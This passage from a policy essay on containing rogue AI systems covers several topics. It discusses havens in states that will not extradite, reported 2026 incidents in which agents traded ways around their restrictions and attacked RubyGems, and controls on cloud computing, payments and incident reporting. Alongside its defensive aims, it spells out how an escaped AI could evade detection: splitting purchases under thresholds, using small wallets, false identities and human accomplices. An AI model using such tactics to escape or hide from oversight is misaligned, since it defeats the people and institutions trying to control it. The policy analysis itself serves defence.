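TraderTraitor and the accused leaders of DanaBot show how much criminals gain from living in a country that will not extradite them. An AI could gain as much from a government that let it keep its computers, because they would be safe from foreign police and the AI would no longer have to hide from its landlord.

But a government has less reason to trust a rogue AI than to trust its own hackers. North Korea's hackers bring in money and can be punished if they keep it. An AI that nobody controls could attack its host. The host could also shut the AI down, so the AI would face one possible enemy instead of many. A government that wanted such a system would probably prefer to control it, which would make it a state weapon and no longer a rogue AI as this account uses the term.

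Neglect seems more likely than a deliberate alliance. A country might have looser rules on computing because it wants to attract AI companies, or its police might lack the staff to answer foreign requests. Gruetzemacher warns that containing an AI spread over several countries would require either coordination or a violation of sovereignty. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the White House took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China in September 2026. A hotline helps with a machine in Shanghai if the Chinese authorities agree that it is dangerous, but not with a machine in a third country.

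Criminals could also shelter an AI in exchange for a share of its earnings. They would be easier to arrest than government officials, and investigators could trace them through their habits and old email addresses.

### How fast defenders act

The record of containment from 2026 is poor. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems and left roughly 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki. They used more than 3,700 identities to trade answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers later found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used in this way. Reuters reported in September that in May such agents had attacked RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Researchers linked them to hundreds of malicious packages, though Ifeng notes that RubyGems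 had not confirmed who was responsible.

None of these agents was trying to survive on its own, and anyone could read the wiki. Even so, the public did not learn about the RubyGems attack until four months after it happened. A population of copies that doubled every three days would grow about a thousandfold in a month if the copies could find enough machines.

Defenders also have to fix security weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Software makers often publish the code for a fix before the update reaches their users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Defenders who used to have days or weeks to install an update may now have less time.

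METR judged that companies could shut down a rogue deployment if they made it a high priority. Companies can do that quickly for their own machines, but it is much harder when the machines belong to fifty cloud customers in twelve countries and nobody is sure that the reports describe the same system.

### Identity checks for buyers of computing

Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Johnson that companies can already limit what agents may do and watch for abnormal behaviour, though this sacrifices some speed and capability. These controls help before an AI escapes, while other measures would hinder one that had already escaped.

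The most direct measure is to make cloud companies verify who rents large amounts of computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not adopted the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later, and the checks still seem to depend largely on the company. A participant in the 2024 discussion had just rented 24 high-end processors without an identity check.

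If a check cost $20, a company spending $10,000 a month on processors would hardly notice, but a student who wanted one processor for an evening would pay more for the check than for the computing. This is a good reason to exempt small purchases, but a rule that started at 100 processors would miss an AI running 99 copies of a small model. And if each cloud company counted only its own sales, a customer could stay under the limit by using several.

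A check would not cover stolen computing or the many processors already in private hands. It can also be fooled, as the North Korean remote workers showed, but a false identity often leaves documents and a helper to trace. Of the four measures here, this one would do most to limit the size of a rogue operation, though it would not prevent a small one.

### Watching for unusual cloud use

Cloud companies already look for fraud and cryptocurrency mining, which is how Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected ROME. They could also look for signs of a self-running AI, such as machines that set up other machines around the clock with no apparent human involvement. But many legitimate AI businesses now show the same signs.

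Suppose 100,000 customers rent AI processors from a company and ten of them are rogue. A test that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Checking them at half an hour each would take some 500 hours, which a large company could manage. Suspending the wrong account would be worse, since it could take down a hospital's booking system, so companies would hesitate to suspend accounts automatically.

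American law does not generally require cloud companies to monitor their customers in this way. The EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from requiring hosting companies to monitor everything their customers store or send. A narrower search would raise fewer objections and work better. Once someone has found one copy of a rogue AI, every cloud company could search its records for the same software or payment address, provided it hears about that copy quickly.

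### Freezing money

Some stablecoin issuers can already freeze their own tokens. The GENIUS Act, a US law from July 2025, requires companies that issue dollar stablecoins under it to be able to freeze or seize tokens when lawfully ordered to. The law is due to take effect by January 2027.

Issuers can freeze funds with little effort, but an innocent owner can lose access to their savings while they contest the freeze. One possible compromise is a short freeze that ends when the owner proves who they are. A person with a passport could do that in a day, while an AI would need a false identity or a human accomplice. The rule would also hurt people who have no papers, or who use cryptocurrency because they have reason to fear their own government.

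A freeze does not work on bitcoin, and even where it works, somebody first has to identify the wallet. Investigators are unlikely to identify a wallet that spends only the $1,000 or so a month that one copy of a small model needs, unless they already suspect that an AI is spending the money.

### Sharing incident reports

Incident reports would make the other measures work better, because cloud companies and stablecoin issuers could learn from them what to look for. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But its definition of loss of control covers only cases that cause death or injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it might have been reportable only under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers.

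Fifteen days is also slow. Copies that doubled every three days would increase 32-fold in that time.

A company has reasons to keep quiet even where the law is clear, since a report can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and having them report incidents themselves. By November 2026 Anthropic had started working with such evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. These arrangements are voluntary, but Amodei wants legislation to require them, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI companies let AI improve itself.

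Reports also have to reach people who can use them. A regulator in Sacramento cannot search a cloud company's records in Frankfurt, and a published report might warn the AI or its operator. A private exchange among cloud companies, AI developers and payment firms could share server and wallet addresses within hours. Computer security has a precedent for this. In November 1988 the Morris worm infected thousands of machines, about a tenth of the internet, within 24 hours. Within days, DARPA, the American defence research agency, paid for a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to future incidents.
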